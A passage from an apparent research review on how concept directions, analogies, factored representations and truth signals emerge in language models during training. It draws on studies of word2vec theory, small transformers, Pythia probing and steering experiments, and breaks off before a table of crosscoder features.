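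The squared-error formula also uses the final table from the start, whereas cross-entropy does not. A model with tiny starting vectors gives each of V words a probability of about 1/V. Its first updates therefore depend on how far each word's actual frequency after a context differs from 1/V, and on how common the context is. Only the final directions are independent of these frequencies. This is consistent with the results of Yao and colleagues, whose language model's embeddings matched next-token frequencies best at the very beginning of training. The order in which a real model learns its first patterns may therefore depend on how often each word follows a context rather than on which words can follow it.

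### How these accounts differ from co-occurrence

The free-vector model is close to the word2vec theory. Both factorize a table that can be computed from the text, and in both the product patterns spoil parallel offsets. They differ in how they treat frequency. Doubling how often *queen* follows a context in which it is already possible would change word2vec's target matrix M*, but not the final directions in the free-vector model. If *queen* appeared once instead of never where chance predicted a thousand occurrences, its entry in the free-vector table would change from 0 to 1, while its entry in M* would move only from −2 to −1.996. Real language models stop training long before frequencies cease to matter, so the difference is most relevant to small models that go through the same text many times.

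If the simplified loss captures what matters, the hidden-concept theory predicts that a concept's offsets will end up perfectly parallel late in training. By contrast, the word2vec theory and the squared-error version of the free-vector model allow the offsets to become more parallel and then less so as the model learns weaker patterns. Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe only the limit of training or a model that already has the right log-odds, so they cannot show when the offsets align. The free-vector result for cross-entropy has the same limitation.

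### The missing transformer

A free vector isn't computed from the words in its context. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "The ruler of a realm is a" start with unrelated vectors, and training can bring them together only because the same words follow both. A transformer computes both vectors from shared weights, so they are similar from the start, and it can also process a context it has never seen. Jiang and colleagues' lookup tables have the same limitation as free vectors.

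Both groups deliberately left out the architecture. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning conditional probabilities, not from any specific architecture. Zhao and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of next-token prediction, and argue that a large enough network can produce whatever vectors the loss favors. As a check, they trained a four-layer transformer on simplified stories until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities among its word and context vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. But this transformer had more dimensions (128) than words (104), and its training data had only about 400 distinct contexts. Large language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens and do not come close to the lowest possible loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list the role of the transformer architecture as an open problem.

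The objection is most serious for long contexts, which almost never occur twice. Each therefore has a single next word, as in the last row of the table above, and the free-vector model predicts that all words end up equally far apart, with no trace of shared concepts. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this on transformers with artificial data in which every input had one right answer, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs with the same color or shape had similar vectors, although nothing in the answers linked them. With enough capacity and time, the models later approached the predicted arrangement, and the similarity faded. The early structure must therefore have come from the inputs, which the free-vector model ignores by design. The paper proposes a modified version of that model, which it describes as preliminary, that takes the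 inputs into account and reproduces the temporary similarity.

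## How do small transformers come to represent analogies, independent factors and truth?

Researchers who invent their own training data know exactly which concepts produced it. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, where they trained networks to add small numbers. Grokking, in which a network suddenly solves new cases long after memorizing its training examples, coincided with parallelograms among the number embeddings. Suppose a network adds the embeddings of its two inputs before computing the answer. If the offset from 1 to 2 equals the offset from 3 to 4, the embeddings of 1 and 4 have the same sum as those of 2 and 3, so a network that has learned 1 + 4 = 5 also gets 2 + 3 right without having seen it.

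Recent experiments of this kind use small transformers, and the concepts are relations, hidden processes and truth.

### Matching entities by their relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on facts about two groups of ten invented entities, here called A1 to A10 and B1 to B10. Every ordered pair in group A gets a random label that stands for a relation, and group B copies the labels. If label 731 links A1 to A4, it also links B1 to B4. The training data contain these facts, two-step chains of them, and statements that match A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and so on, each written as an entity, a special token f and the entity's partner.

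The analogy test checks whether the model can infer a correspondence that was left out of training. The only evidence that A4 corresponds to B4 is in their relations. Nine labeled relations lead to each of them and nine lead away, with the same labels for both.

The model had one layer, one attention head and 128 dimensions. It learned the training facts first, then unseen two-step chains, and finally unseen correspondences. The embeddings of the two groups had visibly lined up by about step 1,000.

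The model answers by using attention to copy information about A4 to the position of f, where the layer adds it to f's own vector. The sum is close to the output vector of B4, so f acts as a single offset that works for every pair. To check this, Minegishi and colleagues measured the cosine between f's embedding and the partner's output vector minus the entity's input vector. The cosine rose together with the probability of the right answer, for both trained and held-out pairs. Unlike the offsets in word2vec with tied weights, this offset goes from an input vector to an output vector.

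They also tracked the Dirichlet energy, here the sum of squared distances between the embeddings of partners. It fell substantially before the model began to solve the analogies. The cosine with f is better evidence of parallel structure, because partners can move closer together without their offsets becoming parallel. If every B entity is 3 units to the right of its partner, the offsets are identical and each pair adds 9 to the sum. If half of the B entities are instead 0.5 units to the right and half are 0.5 units to the left, each pair adds only 0.25, but the offsets of the two halves point in opposite directions.

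### What the analogies depend on

The model needed much more favorable conditions to solve analogies than to follow chains. With 10,000 labels for 90 ordered pairs, nearly every label identifies one pair in each group, but with 100 labels, more than half of the pairs share their label with another pair, and the model never learned the analogies. It also failed when the training data left out 90% of the correspondences or too many of the relations within each group. Changing some of the labels in group B, so that the groups no longer matched exactly, lowered accuracy steadily.

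Training settings and model size also affected whether models learned the analogies. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made the analogies appear earlier at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1. At a strength of 1, it prevented the model from learning the analogies but not the chains. Models with 64 dimensions almost never solved the analogies, those with 128 or 256 often did, and performance fell again at 512. Deeper models did worse at the standard learning rate but did well at a better one, so depth itself did not prevent them from learning the analogies.

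These comparisons are rough because the standard test holds out 10% of ten correspondences, or one pair per run, and the reported results average three runs. The ability also appeared with 100 entities, so it is not limited to tiny tasks.

A model can also lose the ability to complete analogies. With 1,000 labels, the model learned the analogies, but as training continued, the probability it gave to the right partner gradually fell and the Dirichlet energy rose again. Weight decay was off, so it cannot have caused this. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that fitting the training facts more closely disrupted the alignment. In the solved word2vec model, by contrast, later training adds noise to an offset but never removes its shared part.

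Trained language models show a similar pattern from layer to layer. Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 a prompt with two small groups of invented entities and asked for a missing partner. In the later layers, partners moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 74%. Writing the same puzzle in two other ways lowered this to 27% and 9%, so the ability depends heavily on the format. The experiment involved no training, and it doesn't show whether either change causes the other.

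### Similarities before attributes

Suppose a model learns that people use both chairs and sofas for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that the order in which the model learns these facts can determine whether it infers that a chair is furniture too.

In their simplified transformer, all entities start with perpendicular embeddings, and a trainable matrix turns each embedding into a feature vector. Training on "chair, used for, resting" and "sofa, used for, resting" pushes both feature vectors in the same direction, one that favors *resting*. Because the starting weights are small, this shared push soon accounts for nearly all of both vectors, and the cosine between them approaches 1. When the model then learns that a sofa is furniture, it connects *furniture* to a feature vector that the chair shares.

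In the reverse order, the model first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture. These facts don't connect chairs with sofas, so their feature vectors stay nearly perpendicular. The model can later learn that sofas are also for resting by attaching another answer to the sofa's vector, without changing the chair's vector.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the simplified model gets every test case right if it learns the similarities first, and does no better than guessing if it learns them last. The proof's weakness is that, after the first phase, it freezes the matrix that produces the feature vectors, so similarities learned later could not have brought the vectors together. The experiments are more convincing on this point, because GPT-2 failed in the same way with all of its weights trained throughout. The table gives the share of test cases solved,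 with the average cosine between the two entities in parentheses.

| Model | All facts together | Similarities first | Similarities last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.97) | 0% (0.00) |
| GPT-2 | 100% (0.995) | 100% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

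The one-layer transformer and GPT-2 learned from invented tokens. The other three were pretrained models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on sentences about real things. These models may already have learned in pretraining that a chair is furniture, which could explain why they solved a third to a half of the cases even when the similarities came last. The order still made a large difference. The cosines for Qwen-3-8B are weaker evidence, because those in the table use only the strongest 20% of certain activations, and the ordinary cosines hardly differed between the three conditions.

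The same mechanism can connect two facts in a chain. A model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" trains B's output vector on the first fact and B's input vector on the second, and nothing makes the two vectors match. When Xu and colleagues added examples in which B leads to itself, GPT-2 inferred C from A in 99.7% of cases, compared with 0% without these examples.

The result about order shows that two models can fit the same facts equally well and still differ in which entities they represent as similar, depending on what they learned first. It is not directly about parallelograms, because chairs and sofas end up with nearly the same feature vector and the offset between them almost vanishes, whereas in the two-group task partners stay distinct and a common offset links them.

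### Five hidden processes behind one token

A concept's offsets can be parallel only if a model represents that concept separately from the others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers do this when nothing in the tokens reveals that there are separate concepts.

Their data came from five hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, much as each combination of concepts has its own word in Jiang and colleagues' theory. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, and the model receives only an arbitrary number for each. To predict the next token well, it must track what the tokens so far reveal about every process.

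The number of dimensions this takes depends on how the model does it. Consider two processes that can each be on or off. Let p be the probability that the first is on, given the tokens so far, and q the same for the second. A factored representation stores p and q separately and needs two dimensions. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations:

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)

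The four probabilities add up to 1, so three of them can vary freely. If we write a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1, each equals ¼(1 ± a ± b ± ab) for some choice of signs. The third dimension is therefore ab, the product of the two concepts, like the royalty × gender mode that distorts parallelograms in word embeddings.

In the joint representation, switching the first process from off to on moves the vector by (1, 0, −1, 0) if the second process is on, and by (0, 1, 0, −1) if it is off. These offsets are perpendicular. In the factored representation, the two offsets are identical.

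The difference is much larger with five processes. Two numbers summarize what past tokens reveal about the future of any one process, so a factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, including 232 for products of numbers from different processes.

### What the transformer does

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 120 dimensions on sequences of eight tokens. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the last layer's hidden states. By this count, a joint representation would need about 135. The untrained model used about 100. The number fell below ten during roughly the first 1,000 steps, then settled at 11.

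A model with 120 dimensions is too small for a full joint representation, but even one with 480 dimensions, which is large enough, ended up close to the factored representation.

Shai and colleagues found the directions for each process by varying it while holding the other four fixed. This tests whether each process has its own directions, which a low dimension count alone does not prove. After training, the directions for the five processes spanned 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so the processes shared very little. Because distinct directions need not be at right angles, the researchers also measured the overlap between the two main directions of each process and those of every other. The overlap dropped markedly for all ten pairs, and the subspaces became nearly orthogonal.

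The separation begins in the token embeddings, before any layer has combined information from different tokens. After 500,000 steps, the embeddings used about 12 dimensions, as expected if each were a sum of five vectors, one for each hidden symbol. Three of the hidden symbols have three possible values, which span two dimensions, and the other two have four, which span three (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12). As in the attribute model of word embeddings, such sums have exactly parallel offsets. When Shai and colleagues plotted the embeddings along successive pairs of directions, tokens with the same hidden symbol grouped together, but they did not measure the offsets.

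Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, separated the processes less cleanly. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 directions, and one with 64 needed about 16. Both numbers are still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, so the tendency to factor does not seem to require attention.

### When the processes are not independent

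A factored representation can be lossless even when the processes influence one another. In one experiment, the symbols of earlier processes determined the rules that later ones followed. The tokens reveal all the symbols, and therefore which rules applied, so beliefs about each process can be updated separately. The transformer again used about ten dimensions.

Noise in the tokens, however, can make independent factors correlated once a token is seen. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. Suppose each token reports how two fair coins have landed. With ε = 0.5, a report of two heads is equally likely to be real or random, so the probability that both coins show heads is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. Each coin on its own shows heads with probability 0.75, and a model that stores only these two numbers would estimate 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625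 for both. This estimate is too low because it ignores that the token either reports both coins correctly or carries no information about either.

They trained models with noise levels ε between 0 and 0.5. At every noise level, the hidden states shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. With ε up to 0.05, the hidden states stayed near ten dimensions. With more noise, they gradually expanded again, and the models' predictions improved as the models learned how the processes were correlated. Even at ε = 0.5, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

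Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers prefer factored representations even when these make predictions worse. The order of learning may also have a simpler explanation. In word2vec, strong patterns grow before weak ones, and products of concepts tend to be weaker than the concepts themselves. If the correlations caused by noise are similarly weak, a model would learn them last even without a preference for factoring. Researchers could test between these explanations by training a model on two processes whose correlation improves predictions more than the processes do on their own.

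### Why a truth signal is useful

Language models often have a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. No single token marks a statement as true, so the model has to compare the statement with what it has learned. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which this comparison helps the model.

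Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as *France*, *Paris*, *Japan*, *Tokyo*. Both attributes are correct in 99% of the examples and random in the rest. "True" in this task means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject.

A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first pair will give *Tokyo* a probability of about 0.99 after *France*, *Rome*, *Japan*. But *Rome* is not the capital of *France*, so this is one of the random examples, and all 512 attributes are equally likely to come next. The model spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other attributes, so a typical answer gets a probability of 0.00002 and a loss of 10.8. If the model had used the first pair, it could have given every attribute a probability of 1/512, for a loss of 6.2.

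This lowers the loss by 4.6 on 1% of the examples and by 0.01 on the other 99%, where the model's prediction goes from almost certain to certain. The average reduction is about 0.056 per example. If half of the examples were true, it would be 0.69, the largest possible value. The small reduction at 99% may be one reason the truth signal appears late. The signal took even longer to appear when a larger share of the examples were true, though it still appeared at 99.9%.

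Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that real text has the same property in 2,913 news articles, where annotators had labeled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled as certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article both had this label in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is weak support, because an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

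### Facts first, truth later

The model had one transformer layer, with attention and normalization but without the usual feedforward network. Ravfogel and colleagues trained all its weights on 50,000 batches of 128 examples. Within the first 1,000 batches, it had memorized the facts and correctly predicted over 99% of the attributes in true examples. When the first pair was false, it assigned the memorized answer an equally high probability.

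The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when a probe on the hidden state at the second subject began to tell true examples from false ones. By then, the model had seen roughly a million examples, about 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer when the first pair was false.

The comparison requires memorized facts, because a model can identify *Rome* as wrong only if it has learned to predict *Paris*. It also requires false examples, since the fully trainable model never developed the signal when every example was true. A calculation for a simplified version suggests that this is because training on true examples makes the attention focus on the second subject and ignore the first pair.

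### Why normalization is needed

The hidden state at the second subject includes roughly the average of the vectors for the first subject and its attribute. Training makes the vector for a subject nearly opposite to the vector for its correct attribute along the main direction, so the two cancel when the attribute is correct.

Suppose *France* contributes 1 and *Paris* −1 along this direction, while *Japan* contributes −1 and *Tokyo* 1. Every hidden state also has a second coordinate equal to 1.

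| Pair | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| *France*, *Paris* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *Japan*, *Tokyo* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *France*, *Tokyo* | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| *Japan*, *Paris* | (−2, 1) | (−0.89, 0.45) |

Before normalization, the true pairs lie between the two false ones, so no straight line can separate true from false. Normalization divides each vector by its length. The false pairs have longer vectors, so their second coordinate shrinks to 0.45, while that of the true pairs stays at 1. Any threshold between 0.45 and 1 on that coordinate then separates true from false.

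The argument holds for any numbers, as long as the hidden state is the sum of one part for the subject and one for the attribute. The two true pairs then add up to the same total as the two false pairs, because both sets contain the same four words. A linear probe therefore gives the two sets the same total score, so it cannot place both true pairs above a boundary and both false pairs below it. In the trained model, a probe applied before normalization did no better than always guessing the larger class, and probing worked only after normalization.

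Normalization also makes the signal useful for prediction. The part of the hidden state that favors *Tokyo* as the final answer is about the same size whether the first pair is true or false. But the hidden state is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length leaves that part larger, and the model predicts *Tokyo* more confidently.

Ravfogel and colleagues also analyzed a version with fixed, perpendicular embeddings and attention spread evenly over the tokens. They proved that three large training steps, two on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second, are enough to produce the cancellation. Without normalization, the model would learn the facts from these steps but not most of the other weights that the comparison requires.

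### Tests with ordinary sentences and large models

The same order appeared with ordinary sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple statements from CounterFact, a collection of true statements with false variants, and paired them so that both were true or both were false. Transformers with two to nine layers, now with feedforward networks, memorized the facts quickly and separated true from false later. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain why a single direction separates true from false across many types.

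False context affects Llama-3-8B, which the researchers did not train, as the theory predicts. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and the average false hidden state at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences, so this direction affects what the model predicts.

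The two phases overlap in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe detected whether the preceding statements were true. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
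| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the truth signal starts to form while the model is still learning most of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a large model keeps being trained on new facts, whereas the small one is trained on all of its facts early on. The signal in Pythia also emerges gradually over many layers, unlike in the small model, and the researchers found no sign that normalization creates it. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but the one in Pythia probably forms differently.

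### What the tasks leave out

Natural text is much less regular than these tasks. In the analogy task, the relations in one group exactly match those in the other, every pair within a group has a relation, and a special token marks a request for the partner. In natural text, the relations among countries match those among capitals only loosely, and most pairs of words have no stated relation. Minegishi and colleagues found that models did worse on analogies when relations were removed or mismatched, so language models would have to rely on other evidence, such as each word's co-occurrence with the rest of the vocabulary, which word2vec mostly uses. The special token matters less, since the ability also emerged without it, though with lower accuracy.

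The five hidden processes have a token for every combination of symbols, but a real vocabulary has words for only some combinations of attributes. Real concepts also depend on one another in ways that the tokens only partly reveal, as in the experiments with noise. Those experiments suggest that in such cases a model may start with a factored representation and later move away from it.

False statements in natural text are rarely random. People who get a capital wrong usually name another city in the same country, and unreliable text often has a recognizable style. A model could use that style to predict whether a statement is true without comparing the statement with memorized facts. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately excluded such cues, so their results show that a model can develop a truth signal without them, but not whether large models do. True statements also support one another.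 A model that has learned that Paris is in France and France is in Europe could classify a sentence that places Paris in Asia as false, even if no training text corrected that claim.

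## When do concept directions become readable, and when do they affect output?

In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for truth kept improving until the end of training. In the much smaller Pythia-410M, a probe for parts of speech improved fastest near step 500, after only 0.3% of training. Estimates of when a direction starts to affect a model's output range from less than 6% of training to almost the end, depending on the concept and on how researchers choose the direction.

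### How sensitive the loss is to a concept

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The number of training steps roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Five of the concepts are statistics of short token sequences, such as how common a token is or its PMI with the token before it. Four concern syntax, such as a word's part of speech, and three concern meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a person or a place. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states and, following Hewitt and Liang, a control probe on random labels. They measured how readable each concept is by subtracting the control probe's score from the linear probe's score.

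A readable concept may not affect the model's predictions, so Wang and colleagues also computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state at each position in a text. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest, and it is longer where the loss is more sensitive to such changes. They calculated how much of the gradients' total squared length lies along the directions that the probe uses.

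The part-of-speech probe, for example, distinguishes 16 classes, which takes 15 directions, and the hidden states of Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions. On average, 15 random directions would contain 15/1,024 of the total, or about 1.5%. Suppose the probe's directions contain 3.9% and the control probe's directions contain 3.0%. The Concept Energy is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these two shares:

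log₂(3.9 / 3.0) ≈ 0.38

A value of 0 means the probe's directions contain no more than the control's, and a value of 1 means they contain twice as much. The two shares in this example are invented, but 0.38 is the actual median for parts of speech in Pythia-410M from step 64 onward, so the loss is only moderately more sensitive along the probe's directions than along the control's. Medians for the 12 concepts range from 0.08 (a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree) to 1.01 (a token's frequency).

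Concept Energy does not show which way training moves a hidden state. It uses squared lengths, so opposite gradients do not cancel. It can therefore be high even if half of the examples would benefit from a shift one way and half from the opposite shift. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating it as evidence that a model uses a concept.

In Pythia-1B, 59% of the measurements up to step 32 were positive, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. From step 64 onward, 90% were positive. For the seven concepts that sort words into classes, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then usually fell but stayed above zero.

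### Does sensitivity come before readability?

Wang and colleagues compared when each probe's score rose most steeply with when Concept Energy first clearly peaked. They measured steepness on a logarithmic scale of steps, so a rise between steps 64 and 128 counts as much as the same rise between steps 64,000 and 128,000. They counted the two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. They also tried two other ways to date Concept Energy. The table shows for how many of the 12 concepts the Concept Energy event came before, with or after the steepest rise in the probe's score.

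| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: before / with / after | Pythia-1B: before / with / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total over training | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first-peak date strongly supports the idea that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept before the concept becomes easy to read, but the half-total date gives almost no support. The first-peak date is biased early because about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. The half-total date tends to be late because Concept Energy often stays positive long after its peak. The evidence for a consistent order is therefore weaker than "11 of 12" suggests.

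The solved word2vec model gives some idea of how large a lead to expect. The gradient along a mode of strength v is proportional to √v · (λ − v), where λ is the mode's final strength, so the gradient is largest when v reaches λ/3. The strength grows fastest slightly later, at λ/2. With λ = 10 and a starting variance of 0.0001, these points come at times 1.08 and 1.15, which are close enough to count as simultaneous in the comparison above.

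The leads in Pythia-410M were longer. The probes for types of names and categories of nouns improved fastest at about 1.8 times the step of the first energy peak. For categories of verbs, the factor was nearly 60. A peak that early seems unlikely to have caused the later rise, and the Concept Energy for verbs was among the weakest, so the peak may be little more than noise.

### Reading agreement and getting it right

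For subject-verb agreement, Wang and colleagues compared the model's behavior with when the concept's direction became readable and when it began to affect output. English verbs agree with their subjects, so "the keys to the cabinet" needs *are*, even though the nearest noun is singular. The researchers trained a probe on Pythia-410M's hidden states just before the verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They measured behavior with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

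The probe's score rose fastest near step 297, Concept Energy peaked near step 357, and accuracy on BLiMP rose fastest near step 1,414. These steps are approximate because the first two are averages over layers and the last is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the gap between concepts becoming readable and behavior improving is about two checkpoint intervals, which is too large to come from rounding alone.

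Easy cases may explain part of the gap. The last token before the verb predicts the verb's number with 84.7% accuracy, and the probe reached 93% only after roughly step 1,000. The probe may therefore have classified the easy cases correctly near step 300 and the hard ones closer to when behavior improved. A real delay is also plausible, since He et al. found that Pythia-1B's output vectors lagged behind its hidden states over about the same period.

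A concept can also remain readable after its influence on the output has declined. Early in training, the models' predictions approached the overall token frequencies in Wikipedia text. They were closest at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away as the models learned to use context. Probes could read a token's frequency just as well afterward.

### When steering starts to work

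Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text, is a more direct test of influence. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested when steering begins to work in CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They used a checkpoint from every 15,000 training steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, because models without this fine-tuning tended to answer prompts with irrelevant text.

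To find a direction for anger, they paired short scenarios that evoke anger with scenarios that evoke another emotion. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one hidden state from the other within each pair, and took the main direction among these differences. They then multiplied this direction by 40 and added it in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how angry the replies were, on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

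Adding the direction had no notable effect on anger until about 68% of training, after which the effect increased sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust followed, but their results were still inconclusive at the end. The model could express anger when prompted before steering toward anger worked, so an inability to write angry text does not explain the delay.

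She and colleagues also looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Early in training, adding such a direction lowered accuracy. It began to raise accuracy at these points:

| Questions | Share of training |
|---|---|
| OBQA (facts) | 65% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (common-sense reasoning) | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions of the same kind) | 99% |

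For the two ARC tests, the improvement appears only at the very end of training, so there are no later checkpoints to confirm that it lasts. The differences between concepts are more informative than the exact timing. They show that steering starts to work at different times for different concepts, rather than for all of them once a model becomes capable enough.

These dates depend on both how well researchers find a direction and how the model responds to it. Before 48% of training, the anger direction barely aligned with the hidden states for new scenarios. A probe trained on labeled examples might have found a better direction at the same checkpoint. The push was also the same size at every checkpoint, so it would have less effect if the model's hidden states grew longer during training.

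### A bad target or an unresponsive model?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, came closer to separating these explanations. Their prompts assign a task to each of six entities, add distracting text, and end with a question about which task one entity was assigned. They tested whether a probe could read the correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

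When the model gave a wrong answer, the researchers pushed its hidden state away from that answer and toward either the right answer, which they supplied, or the answer that the probe read from the hidden state. The push was half as long as the hidden state. For comparison, they also pushed in a random direction. The table shows how often each push corrected the model's error.

| Model | Step | Toward the right answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
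|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, after 5.6% of training, the smaller model already responded strongly to steering toward the right target. The probe's answer was a much worse target at that point. Steering toward it slightly lowered accuracy across all prompts, from 25.5% to 23.8%, whereas at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. If the researchers had tried only the probe's answer, they could have concluded that steering becomes useful late because the model does not respond earlier. In the larger model, the response to the right target also improved a great deal after step 8,000.

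This result cannot explain the delay in CrystalCoder, because the task differs too much from steering emotions. But it shows that when steering fails early in training, that is weak evidence that the model was insensitive to the direction at that point. The result also does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because pushing toward the right answer supplies information the model may not have had.

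On prompts that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe identified the correct task in 23% of cases at step 1,000 and in 83% at the end of training, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six tasks. A wrong answer doesn't establish that the model reads this information and then loses it on the way to the output.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, yet you can always tell the right answer from B's score. To check for this, they trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the possible answers. On newly worded prompts that the finished model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%. They found no evidence that the hidden state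 contained more information about the answer than the scores did.

### How much of a hidden state do predictions need?

Steering tests whether adding something to a hidden state changes the output. A complementary test removes parts of the hidden state and checks whether the output stays the same. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on eight checkpoints from each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B.

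At each checkpoint, they broke the hidden states into components and gave every component a weight between 0 and 1. They replaced the hidden state with the weighted sum and let the rest of the model continue from there. A penalty on the total weight favored keeping as little as possible. They chose the weights either to reproduce the hidden state or to preserve the model's predictions, and tested the results on new text. These are the medians across the seven models:

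| Goal | Weight kept | Loss of accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the hidden state | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| Preserve the predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every hidden state with the average would give an error of 1. The small set of components that preserves predictions therefore misses nearly all the variation between hidden states. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, such as Pythia-410M, the method allows 513 components, so 6.6% is equivalent to about 34 components at full weight.

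A probe could therefore read many concepts that hardly affect the next token. However, the test covers only one prediction per text, so a component that is unnecessary for that prediction could still matter for another token or another kind of text.

Despite its title, the study does not establish when concepts become sufficient. Bernas and colleagues set no threshold for sufficiency and did not track individual components across checkpoints. With the same penalty, the remaining components disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M, a model trained to fill in missing words. The models therefore share no trend that would give a date. The components are also unnamed, so one cannot tell whether any of them represents gender, tense or another familiar concept.

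### From particular tokens to grammatical classes

To follow individual features through training, researchers must match them across checkpoints. If they train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 100 in one has no connection to feature 100 in another. A crosscoder avoids this by using one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. For each token, it combines the hidden states from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from that list. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, which can be close to zero where the feature is absent.

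In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each. For Pythia-1B, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000). Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. This is consistent with the steepest rise that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia-410M.

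For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right verb form. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for the checkpoints in the crosscoder. Here are some of the features from the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints:

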